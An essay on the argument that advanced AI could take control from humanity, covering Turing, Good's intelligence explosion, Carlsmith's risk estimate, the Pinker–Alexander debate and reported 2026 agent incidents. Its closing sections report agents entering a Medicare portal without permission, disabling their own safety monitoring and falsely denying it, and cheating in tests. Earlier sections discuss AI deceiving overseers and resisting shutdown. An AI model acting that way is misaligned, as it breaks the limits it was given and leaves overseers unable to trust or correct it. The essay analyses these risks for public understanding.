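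Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected machines to overtake people by learning. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a 1951 talk in which he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel "greatly humbled".

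Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained how people could lose control of machines without the machines rebelling. Many of his contemporaries dismissed Butler because they thought a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) answered them with the example of a checkers program that learned from past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

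Wiener warned that machines act faster than people can understand them, so people may discover a problem too late to intervene. Machines also follow instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine trained on war games could adopt a policy that wins on points but destroys the country it is defending. Wiener argued that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the goal they actually want. He also didn't expect better machines to be more obedient. He compared them to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and subservient but can't have both completely.

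The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea that machines would improve machines. Good (1962) imagined that engineers had built a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but spending slightly more again would produce one with the potential of a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

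Good developed the point in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn design better ones, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". In a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, but it did not. Good was not predicting doom in 1965, since the paper begins by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine soon.

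### The argument in five steps

Later writers combined these ideas into an argument that does not depend on machines being malicious:

1. Humans dominate other species because of their intelligence.
2. Machines can become more intelligent than humans.
3. The most useful machines will be agents.
4. The goals of these agents may not be ours.
5. Most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.

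If all five claims are true, people could have to compete for control with agents more capable than they are. A fast intelligence explosion would leave people much less time to correct mistakes, but the argument does not depend on one.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a "gorilla problem". Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do. The AI researcher Richard Ngo draws the parallel with AI in his "second species argument". If people build agents that are better than humans at the tasks that give humans control of the world, humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

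In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) finds this kind of comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single uneducated human would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human power may owe more to accumulated culture and technology than to individual brains. Above all, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control many aspects of how they build AI. Carlsmith replies that AI systems can also use technology and form groups, and that partial control over how an agent is made may not give people enough control over what it does. The case of the gorillas shows that a species can lose control of its future without anyone wishing it harm, but it is weak evidence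 about how likely that is when the weaker party designs the stronger one.

### What AI could do in 2026

Carlsmith's general reason for thinking machines can outdo people is that brains have physical limits computers lack. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while modern chips run at around two billion cycles a second. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Speed and size are not enough, because computers had both for decades before they could hold a conversation.

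The results of 2026 are better evidence. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

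Mathematics suits AI unusually well because people and software can check a proof. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that much recent progress came from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. He suggests that performance may level off on tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

Ord has a similar reservation about the best-known measure of AI's progress, the evaluation group METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task an AI can complete reliably, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the horizon was about four minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and has recently doubled about every four months. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When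 AI builds itself* describes as close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. Ord argues that even an AI with an infinite horizon could lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, because such a horizon would mean only that it never fails at the kinds of task in the test.

Research is a harder test of judgment than routine computer work because nobody knows the right next step in advance. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

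Anthropic has also tried to estimate how much of its own research AI now does. It introduced its method in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the details. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's share on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Staff at least collaborated with AI on more than 90% of the work,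 but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

A company's model is not a neutral judge of its own importance. The exact percentage deserves less trust than the direction of change, and AI can lead a task without doing it better than people would. Still, these figures and the mathematical results together make it very hard to maintain that machines cannot exceed people at demanding intellectual work. They already do at some of it, though it is uncertain how general the advantage will become.

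### The intelligence explosion

Anthropic's figure is also relevant to Good's feedback loop. The philosopher David Chalmers defends the loop by induction, in an argument Yampolskiy (2017) summarises in *The Singularity May Be Near*. If every AI can create one slightly more capable than itself, enough generations will produce superintelligence. This assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh objects that returns may diminish. If one improvement adds half of the original intelligence, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, the system can improve forever without ever doubling its original intelligence.

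*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises the growth assumptions in more detail. The hypothesis holds that self-improving AI will gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above us as we are above mice. Thorstad doubts that such multiples of intelligence have a definite meaning, but grants for the sake of argument that they do. Even exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years.

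Theorists often model the growth of machine intelligence as hyperbolic, which means that it would reach infinity on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that hyperbolic growth tends not to last. For example, a 1960 model extrapolated the world population's hyperbolic growth and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

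Thorstad's next reason for scepticism is that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of components on a chip doubled roughly every two years, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so companies put vastly more money and labour into it to maintain that pace.

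The chip industry could keep going because it could add researchers, and AI that does research would be a new supply of them. Ord sets out the contest between these two effects with an equation from the economics of growth:

growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is how efficiently AI software uses computing power, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the benefit of adding researchers, and is at most 1 because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, β makes growth slower than exponential. But if AIs do the research, L equals computing power multiplied by A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. With computing power fixed, A then grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

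Growth is therefore faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, and slower if β is larger. For example, if λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, the exponent would be 1.2 and the growth rate would rise. If β were 0.9 instead, the exponent would be 0.8, the growth rate would fall, and the explosion would end. Thorstad's examples are good evidence that β is above zero, but they do not show that it is above λ.

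Ord is nonetheless sceptical about growth towards infinity because AI improves in rounds, which the equation does not show. One system has to exist before it can help to build the next. If every round takes three months, there are only four a year, and capability remains finite however much each round adds. Capability could reach infinity by a given date only if the rounds got shorter quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit before then. If the first took ten months and each later round took 10% less time than the one before, they would all fit into 100 months (10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on).

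Ord doubts that real rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter like this. Replacing today's most advanced chipmaking technology would take decades, and designing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model stays the same. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI takes over from human researchers, settle into a fast exponential rate, and finally level off at a ceiling, which might be far below the limits of intelligence or far above human intelligence.

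Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only ten times as fast. Companies can remove this limit by no longer having people review the code, which is what worries people who fear losing control of AI.

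Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that an intelligence explosion is coming, and Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't settle the question. But the doomsday threat theory requires far less than infinite growth. Thorstad gives a thousandfold increase in twenty years as an example of growth probably too slow to count as an explosion, yet it would still leave humans far behind within the lifetime of most people now alive.

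### Why build agents?

A very intelligent system that only answered questions would be much safer than one that pursued its own plans, but Carlsmith expects companies to build the second kind anyway. The systems that concern him have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and their picture of the world includes what they could do with more power. Many jobs that people want AI to do require planning and an accurate picture of the world, and these abilities may also appear as by-products when developers make systems more sophisticated.

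The alternative is to divide the work among many specialised systems, none of which plans for the whole. Carlsmith took this possibility seriously in 2021 and warned against relying on intuitions about which tasks require an agent. Since then AI companies have strongly favoured agents. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents. Specialised systems may still be safer, but they would now have to replace agents that companies already use on a huge scale.

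### Intelligence without good goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the things it pursues for their own sake. Carlsmith uses the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess to answer the many people who doubt this because they think a sufficiently wise machine would work out what is right and then do it. Making the AI more intelligent would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win or to reduce poverty, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "good".

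A more difficult objection is that little follows from the orthogonality thesis even if it is true. As Carlsmith notes, crediting Chalmers, some goals could be strongly correlated with intelligence in practice even though every combination is possible in principle. Companies also don't pick their models' goals at random, since they train the models on human writing and reward them for being helpful. It is therefore a mistake to infer from orthogonality alone that AI will probably have terrible goals.

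Orthogonality only removes the hope that intelligence will correct bad goals by itself. The case for expecting bad goals has to rest on how developers train AI. Carlsmith worries that developers select systems for their behaviour without directly controlling or understanding the goals behind it. The results were unintended both with flattering chatbots and in Wiener's bottle factory. How often training produces bad goals is an empirical question, and the answer could change as methods improve.

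### Resources and the off switch

The usual reply to LeCun and Zador rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals, such as curing malaria and winning at chess, would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues therefore attribute the danger to indifference and competition for resources, not malice, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an early statement of MIRI's case. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI, which would resist efforts to contain it, with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

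An AI can have a reason to seek power without seeking it, just as almost everyone could use more money but very few people rob banks. An agent whose task ends this afternoon would gain little from taking over the world, and an agent with strong scruples might leave useful power alone. Carlsmith agrees that much depends on how far ahead an AI's goals reach and what opportunities it has, and thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a great deal.

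The reply depends on the word "visible", because an agent with long-term goals might behave well while people could still correct it and seek power only later. To do this, it would need to know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats this knowledge as a precondition of the danger. Carlsmith considers such deception possible but only under fairly specific conditions, since the agent must care about what happens after its release and its developers must fail to notice. Instrumental convergence therefore gives good grounds to expect some capable agents to have a reason to seek power, but much weaker grounds to expect most to act on it.

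### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith turned these considerations into a probability for the years up to 2070 by estimating how likely each claim is if all the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability, given the claims above it | All claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced, planning, strategically aware AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
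| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The two 40% figures lower it the most. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, and companies to face lawsuits, regulation and public anger if they ignored them. A trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far from the end of human control. After a disaster on that scale, governments might ban some systems or sign treaties, much as accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. Such corrections could fail if AI improves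 too fast, or if safe systems cost so much more than risky ones that careful companies lose out.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The original figure was tentative. Carlsmith's low and high values for the six claims gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood.

AI progress since 2021 also affects the estimate. Someone who thinks the agents of 2026 make the first two claims nearly certain can replace 65% and 80% with 100%. The other four probabilities multiply to 9.9%, so the estimate nearly doubles even if that person is no more pessimistic about safety.

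A common objection is that multiplying many stages makes almost anything look unlikely, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any claim a probability near 100%, so each extra stage pushes the total down. Six claims at 90% each give 53%, and ten give 35%, even if the longer list describes the same event in smaller pieces. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier claims have come true when they estimate the later ones. If companies have already released dangerous AI and lost control of it badly enough to do a trillion dollars of damage, institutions have probably been coping poorly, so the estimated chance that they fail again should be higher. A catastrophe could also happen without all six claims being true. For example, an unsafe system might escape by accident even though nobody found it attractive to release.

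Carlsmith accepts the last point, and calls the product a lower bound to which perhaps another percentage point or two should be added. To test whether the number of stages mattered, Carlsmith also combined the six claims into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These again give about 5%, though Carlsmith admits that someone already used to the first answer was likely to reproduce it. A single overall guess can err in the opposite direction, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also thought the number might be too high, because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people Carlsmith discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

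### The argument for near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say they think estimates like these are much too low. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, it will almost certainly kill everybody.

Some proponents of the doomsday threat theory say that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that nobody can tell from a model's billions of numbers what goals it will have once it is much more capable. They compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so gave humans a taste for sweetness. Humans then invented sweeteners with no calories. In the same way, they argue, a superintelligence might pursue a goal that is only loosely related to its training and does not involve keeping people alive. It would seek the Earth's energy and materials for that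 goal and be able to take them, and developers would not get a second try.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a detailed forecast of how people would die, and don't think they need one. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. On this view, many routes lead to the same outcome, so multiplying the probabilities along one route doesn't give the total risk.

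They claim that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building it. Because this claim is conditional, it should be compared with Carlsmith's last four claims, whose probabilities multiply to about 10%, and even those concern systems that may fall well short of superintelligence. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Near-certainty requires extreme confidence on such points, since giving each of the last four claims a probability of 95% still yields only 81%.

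The comparisons with evolution and chess do not justify that much confidence. Evolution could not examine early humans, notice that their tastes were drifting from what it had selected for and retrain them, whereas developers can test a model and change it many times before release. Carlsmith still finds the analogy "somewhat sobering", because selecting for behaviour did produce minds with other goals. The chess comparison shows that a superior AI would probably win if it opposed us, but not that it would oppose us. Yudkowsky and Soares argue well that nobody can yet guarantee a superintelligence's goals, and that a mistake could be final. Their argument is enough to make LeCun's estimate of effectively zero look reckless, but it does not show that everyone will almost certainly die.

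## Whether greater intelligence would bring power over people

A machine that was better than people at all intellectual work would have to do more than think to endanger them. Its intelligence would have to enable it to do things in the world, such as run a laboratory or win over an official. Those capabilities would have to give it power, meaning control over money, institutions, weapons or other things people depend on. It would then have to use that power in ways that harm people. People arguing about AI often go from "more intelligent" to "in control" to "dangerous" within a sentence, although someone can accept one of these steps and reject the next.

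The most extensive recent dispute about them is between the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that formal debates reward clever retorts and reduce a complex issue to two sides. Pinker stood by the claim that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that consumes human bodies as raw material for paperclips. Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

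Alexander and Pinker differ more in tone than in policy, as Robbins (2026) points out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody that awards points to each side in the novelist's voice. Both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it now. But Alexander also wants limits on computing power, and thinks that if alignment research falls short, the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

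### Is intelligence a quantity?

Pinker's first objection is that people who fear superintelligence have a crude idea of intelligence. They treat it as an amount of power that increases from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and eventually to a machine that knows everything. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others", and that it also needs knowledge about the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. A pocket calculator, for example, is far better than any human at arithmetic but useless at everything else, and it could not predict tomorrow's weather by calculation alone.

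Alexander replies without defining intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will exceed humans. He grants that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling reason to think this will happen just before AI reaches the human level.

Alexander also argues that intelligence behaves like a quantity even in animals. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called *g*, the general factor behind IQ tests. Pinker has defended this finding in humans. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and across primate species, and others have extended the work to birds. Alexander suggests that the factor may depend on something as basic as the number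 of neurons. AI models show the pattern too. Those that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

This is good evidence that intelligence is not just a collection of unrelated tricks, but it does not show that intelligence can be increased indefinitely. Athletes who sprint well also tend to jump well, so a statistician could extract a general factor of athletic ability from decathlon results. It would not follow that an athlete with enough of this ability could jump over a house. A general factor describes how abilities vary together among the people, animals or machines tested. It does not show what would happen far outside their range of ability.

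Pinker could also explain the correlation among AI models by the fact that newer models generally have more computing power, better data and more engineers, which could improve many separate mechanisms at once. For forecasting, though, it hardly matters whether AI has one general ability or a thousand separate ones if the same investment keeps improving nearly all of them.

Pinker's point about knowledge is stronger, and resembles Narayanan's point about clinical trials. But human scientists face the same limits, and an AI could get ahead of people by drawing more from the same observations. Similarly, the better of two poker players wins over time even if both know equally little about each other's cards. Pinker's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will be omniscient or make instant progress, but not a reason to think that it will remain below the human level.

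### Pinker's predictions about language models

Alexander checked Pinker's view of intelligence against Pinker's forecasts, because that view implies things about what AI should be able to do. Alexander says Pinker doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become more intelligent, and accuses him of repeating the mistake with each new generation of AI.

The best-documented case is from 2022, when Pinker and Alexander discussed whether larger language models would overcome the failures of smaller ones. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that Pinker, Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter were mostly more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table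 after someone puts down two and adds another. Pinker guessed that later models would not solve such problems, but Alexander predicted that they would, and GPT-4 did.

In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". That forecast has also done badly. METR's time horizon has doubled repeatedly, which is exponential growth. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

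Alexander was arguing against Pinker when he chose these examples, so they are probably not a fair sample of everything Pinker has said about AI. They are still damaging, because Pinker was applying the same theory he now uses against superintelligence. He treated a model's blunders as signs of what its mechanism lacked, but the next model often got those problems right. Anyone who points to a failure of today's AI should therefore explain why more training or a better design wouldn't fix it.

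The other side has made bad forecasts too. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Pinker also mocks *AI 2027* because 2027, the most likely year in its forecast at publication, was about six weeks away when he wrote. The median dates were somewhat later, and the story places the extinction itself in mid-2030, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim is about the direction of change as well as its speed and scale. Pinker's failed forecasts were about the direction. A sceptic who accepts that AI will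 keep improving can still doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, or that the world would change as quickly as the software.

Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would not show whether AI will gain power. Chimpanzees score higher than mice on the general factor of intelligence that Alexander cites, but, as Carlsmith noted, they have never controlled the fate of mice.

### From capability to power

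A brilliant prisoner is very capable but has little power. To gain power, an AI would need to get access to computers, money, machinery or people willing to act for it, and keep that access if people tried to take it away.

Some proponents of the doomsday threat theory treat the step from greater intelligence to power over people as almost automatic. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, quotes Nate Soares's fear of an AI that could start with almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. Korman objects that if superintelligence means an AI smart enough to bypass any security control, then it is uncontrollable by definition. Such a definition is not evidence about what machines can do. Korman's objection is correct, but it applies only to that definition. On the usual definition, whether a superintelligence could bypass a particular control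 is an open question that depends on the control.

Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* describes an email exchange with Pinker that grew out of an article about diminishing returns to intelligence. If returns diminish, each increase in intelligence adds less than the last to what its owner can achieve. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful ten-year-old can force a draw against any opponent, so a superintelligence would gain nothing. Persuasion and war are much more complicated, and nobody knows how near humans are to the best possible play.

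According to Robbins, Pinker also regards AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as a safeguard against an apocalypse, because a machine that killed everyone would lose its supply of both. Alexander replies that people will choose to give AI power over them.

AI's dependence on people does protect them today, since no AI could run a chip factory and its suppliers without them. That protection would end if robots and AI systems took over the work, which is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*. In the ending that Pinker quotes, the AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It then brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and for about three months it fills prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It kills people only after that, when they have become an obstacle and it no longer needs them. People can also depend on AI, and a country whose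 hospitals, banks and power stations all relied on one AI system would find it very hard to switch that system off.

### Six conditions for extinction

Alexander has put the probability that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", in a phrase that Robbins quotes, and tries to show that this one is too high by breaking extinction into parts. Pinker's answer lists six things that would all have to happen:

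1. A superhuman AI appears that can invent extraordinary weapons by itself.
2. It forms the goal, or an intermediate goal, of killing every human being.
3. It hides this from the engineers who build, test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It gains the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on remote islands, in submarines and in bunkers.
5. It overcomes resistance from governments, armies, public health services, other AI systems and everybody who wants to live.
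6. It carries out the whole plan perfectly in a world full of surprises.

If the total probability is 30% and all six conditions are equally likely, each must be about 82% likely, since 0.82 to the sixth power is about 0.30. Pinker finds it absurd to be that confident about all six. At 50% each, the total would be under 2%.

This calculation is the same kind as Carlsmith's, so the objection about multiplying many stages also applies. An AI that can invent new weapons, and has already fooled its makers and escaped, has shown that it can overcome at least some resistance. If someone gives each of the first three conditions a probability of 70%, and each of the last three a probability of 90% once the earlier ones have been met, the combined probability is 0.7³ × 0.9³, or 25%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that Alexander doesn't need to be 82% sure of every condition in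 advance.

Pinker's list also requires more than the doomsday threat theory does. An AI could end human control without wanting anyone dead, reaching the last submarine or executing its plan perfectly. Removing those requirements makes the catastrophe more likely, but some people would survive and might recover control. The list is most useful against vivid stories of a sudden massacre, in which each added detail makes the story more gripping but less probable. In 2023 Pinker made a similar complaint, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that believers in the danger pile up one dubious assumption after another.

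Pinker's jibe about decimal points fairly describes where the numbers come from. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, gives an example of a doomsday risk that scientists could calculate. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. They calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. No comparable theory exists for the behaviour of a superintelligence, but that makes low estimates as uncertain as high ones, and governments still have to decide how much risk to accept.

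### From power to harm

Pinker has long argued that an intelligent tool would not develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", which is close to LeCun and Zador's argument. Both arguments meet the same reply, that instrumental convergence does not depend on any lust for power. Commenters who quoted Pinker's line in a discussion of the 2022 scaling debate were dismayed that he seemed unfamiliar with the concept.

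The mathematician Timothy Gowers once raised a more basic objection: an AI would have to want to kill us, and it was far from clear that AI has wants at all. This was his main argument in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released. Gowers (2026) reconsiders it in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, written after he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He now calls his old arguments "layer-1", meaning that they occur to people when they first think about the subject and have well-known rejoinders. He says he is far too uncertain to recommend any position, but he wants people who dismiss the risk to answer those rejoinders.

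One rejoinder is that an AI can be dangerous without feelings or desires in the human sense. A navigation app has no desire to get anyone home, but it finds another route when a road is closed. This kind of persistence becomes dangerous when an agent is capable enough and meets a barrier that people put there for good reason. Robbins's Ayn Rand insists that a machine "wants nothing" and was built to please, but its lack of wants would do little to protect the owner of a system that stood between an agent and the end of its task.

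The step from power to harm needs a separate argument. An AI could be persistent and also respect limits, just as a determined salesperson may never consider robbing a customer. Alexander argues that a machine can have goals its builders did not intend. The earlier examples of flattering chatbots and the sepsis tool support that claim, but they do not show that an unintended goal would usually be strong enough to override everything else the system had learned. Until 2026, most of the evidence on that point came from laboratory tests and small failures. Then AI companies began to disclose cases in which their agents had got into other people's systems.

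### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In one case, on 18 June, an agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Korman reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed Medicare's public inbox. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal health records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

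On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It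 found no attempt at concealment.

Tests outside the companies suggest that such behaviour varies widely between models. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

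These figures give technological optimists some encouragement. The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and two models from the same company differed by a factor of nearly eight. Making agents capable therefore doesn't inevitably make them cheat, and developers can probably reduce cheating a great deal. But part of the difference may reflect skill, because a model that can finish a task honestly has less reason to cheat. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it would at work. If even a 0.8% rate held outside the tests, it would mean 8,000 cases in a million runs.

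### Security failures or pursuit of goals?

Korman thinks the Medicare breach illustrates a mundane danger. An agent got into a system it should not have been able to enter, and the company took almost three months to tell the owner. Security engineers know how to deal with such problems by limiting what software can reach, watching what it does and reporting breaches quickly. Korman says AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes the danger worse. If developers believe that nothing can contain a superintelligence and that alignment is the only hope, they have less reason to invest in containment.

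The criticism fits some AI researchers. Korman quotes one at OpenAI, who posts as Roon, as saying that human ingenuity will not contain these systems in the long run and that people must make them not want to do bad things. The criticism fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because they want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Someone can also believe that security will eventually fail without neglecting it now.

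Jerry Kaplan, who in 1979 earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, shares Korman's impatience. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he calls the idea that AI systems will realise they are being exploited and rise up against humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He does worry about cybersecurity and about who is liable when a product causes harm. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but says agents are different. Few serious proponents of the doomsday threat theory expect AI to rise up out of resentment, so Kaplan's strongest criticism applies to a popular version of the theory.

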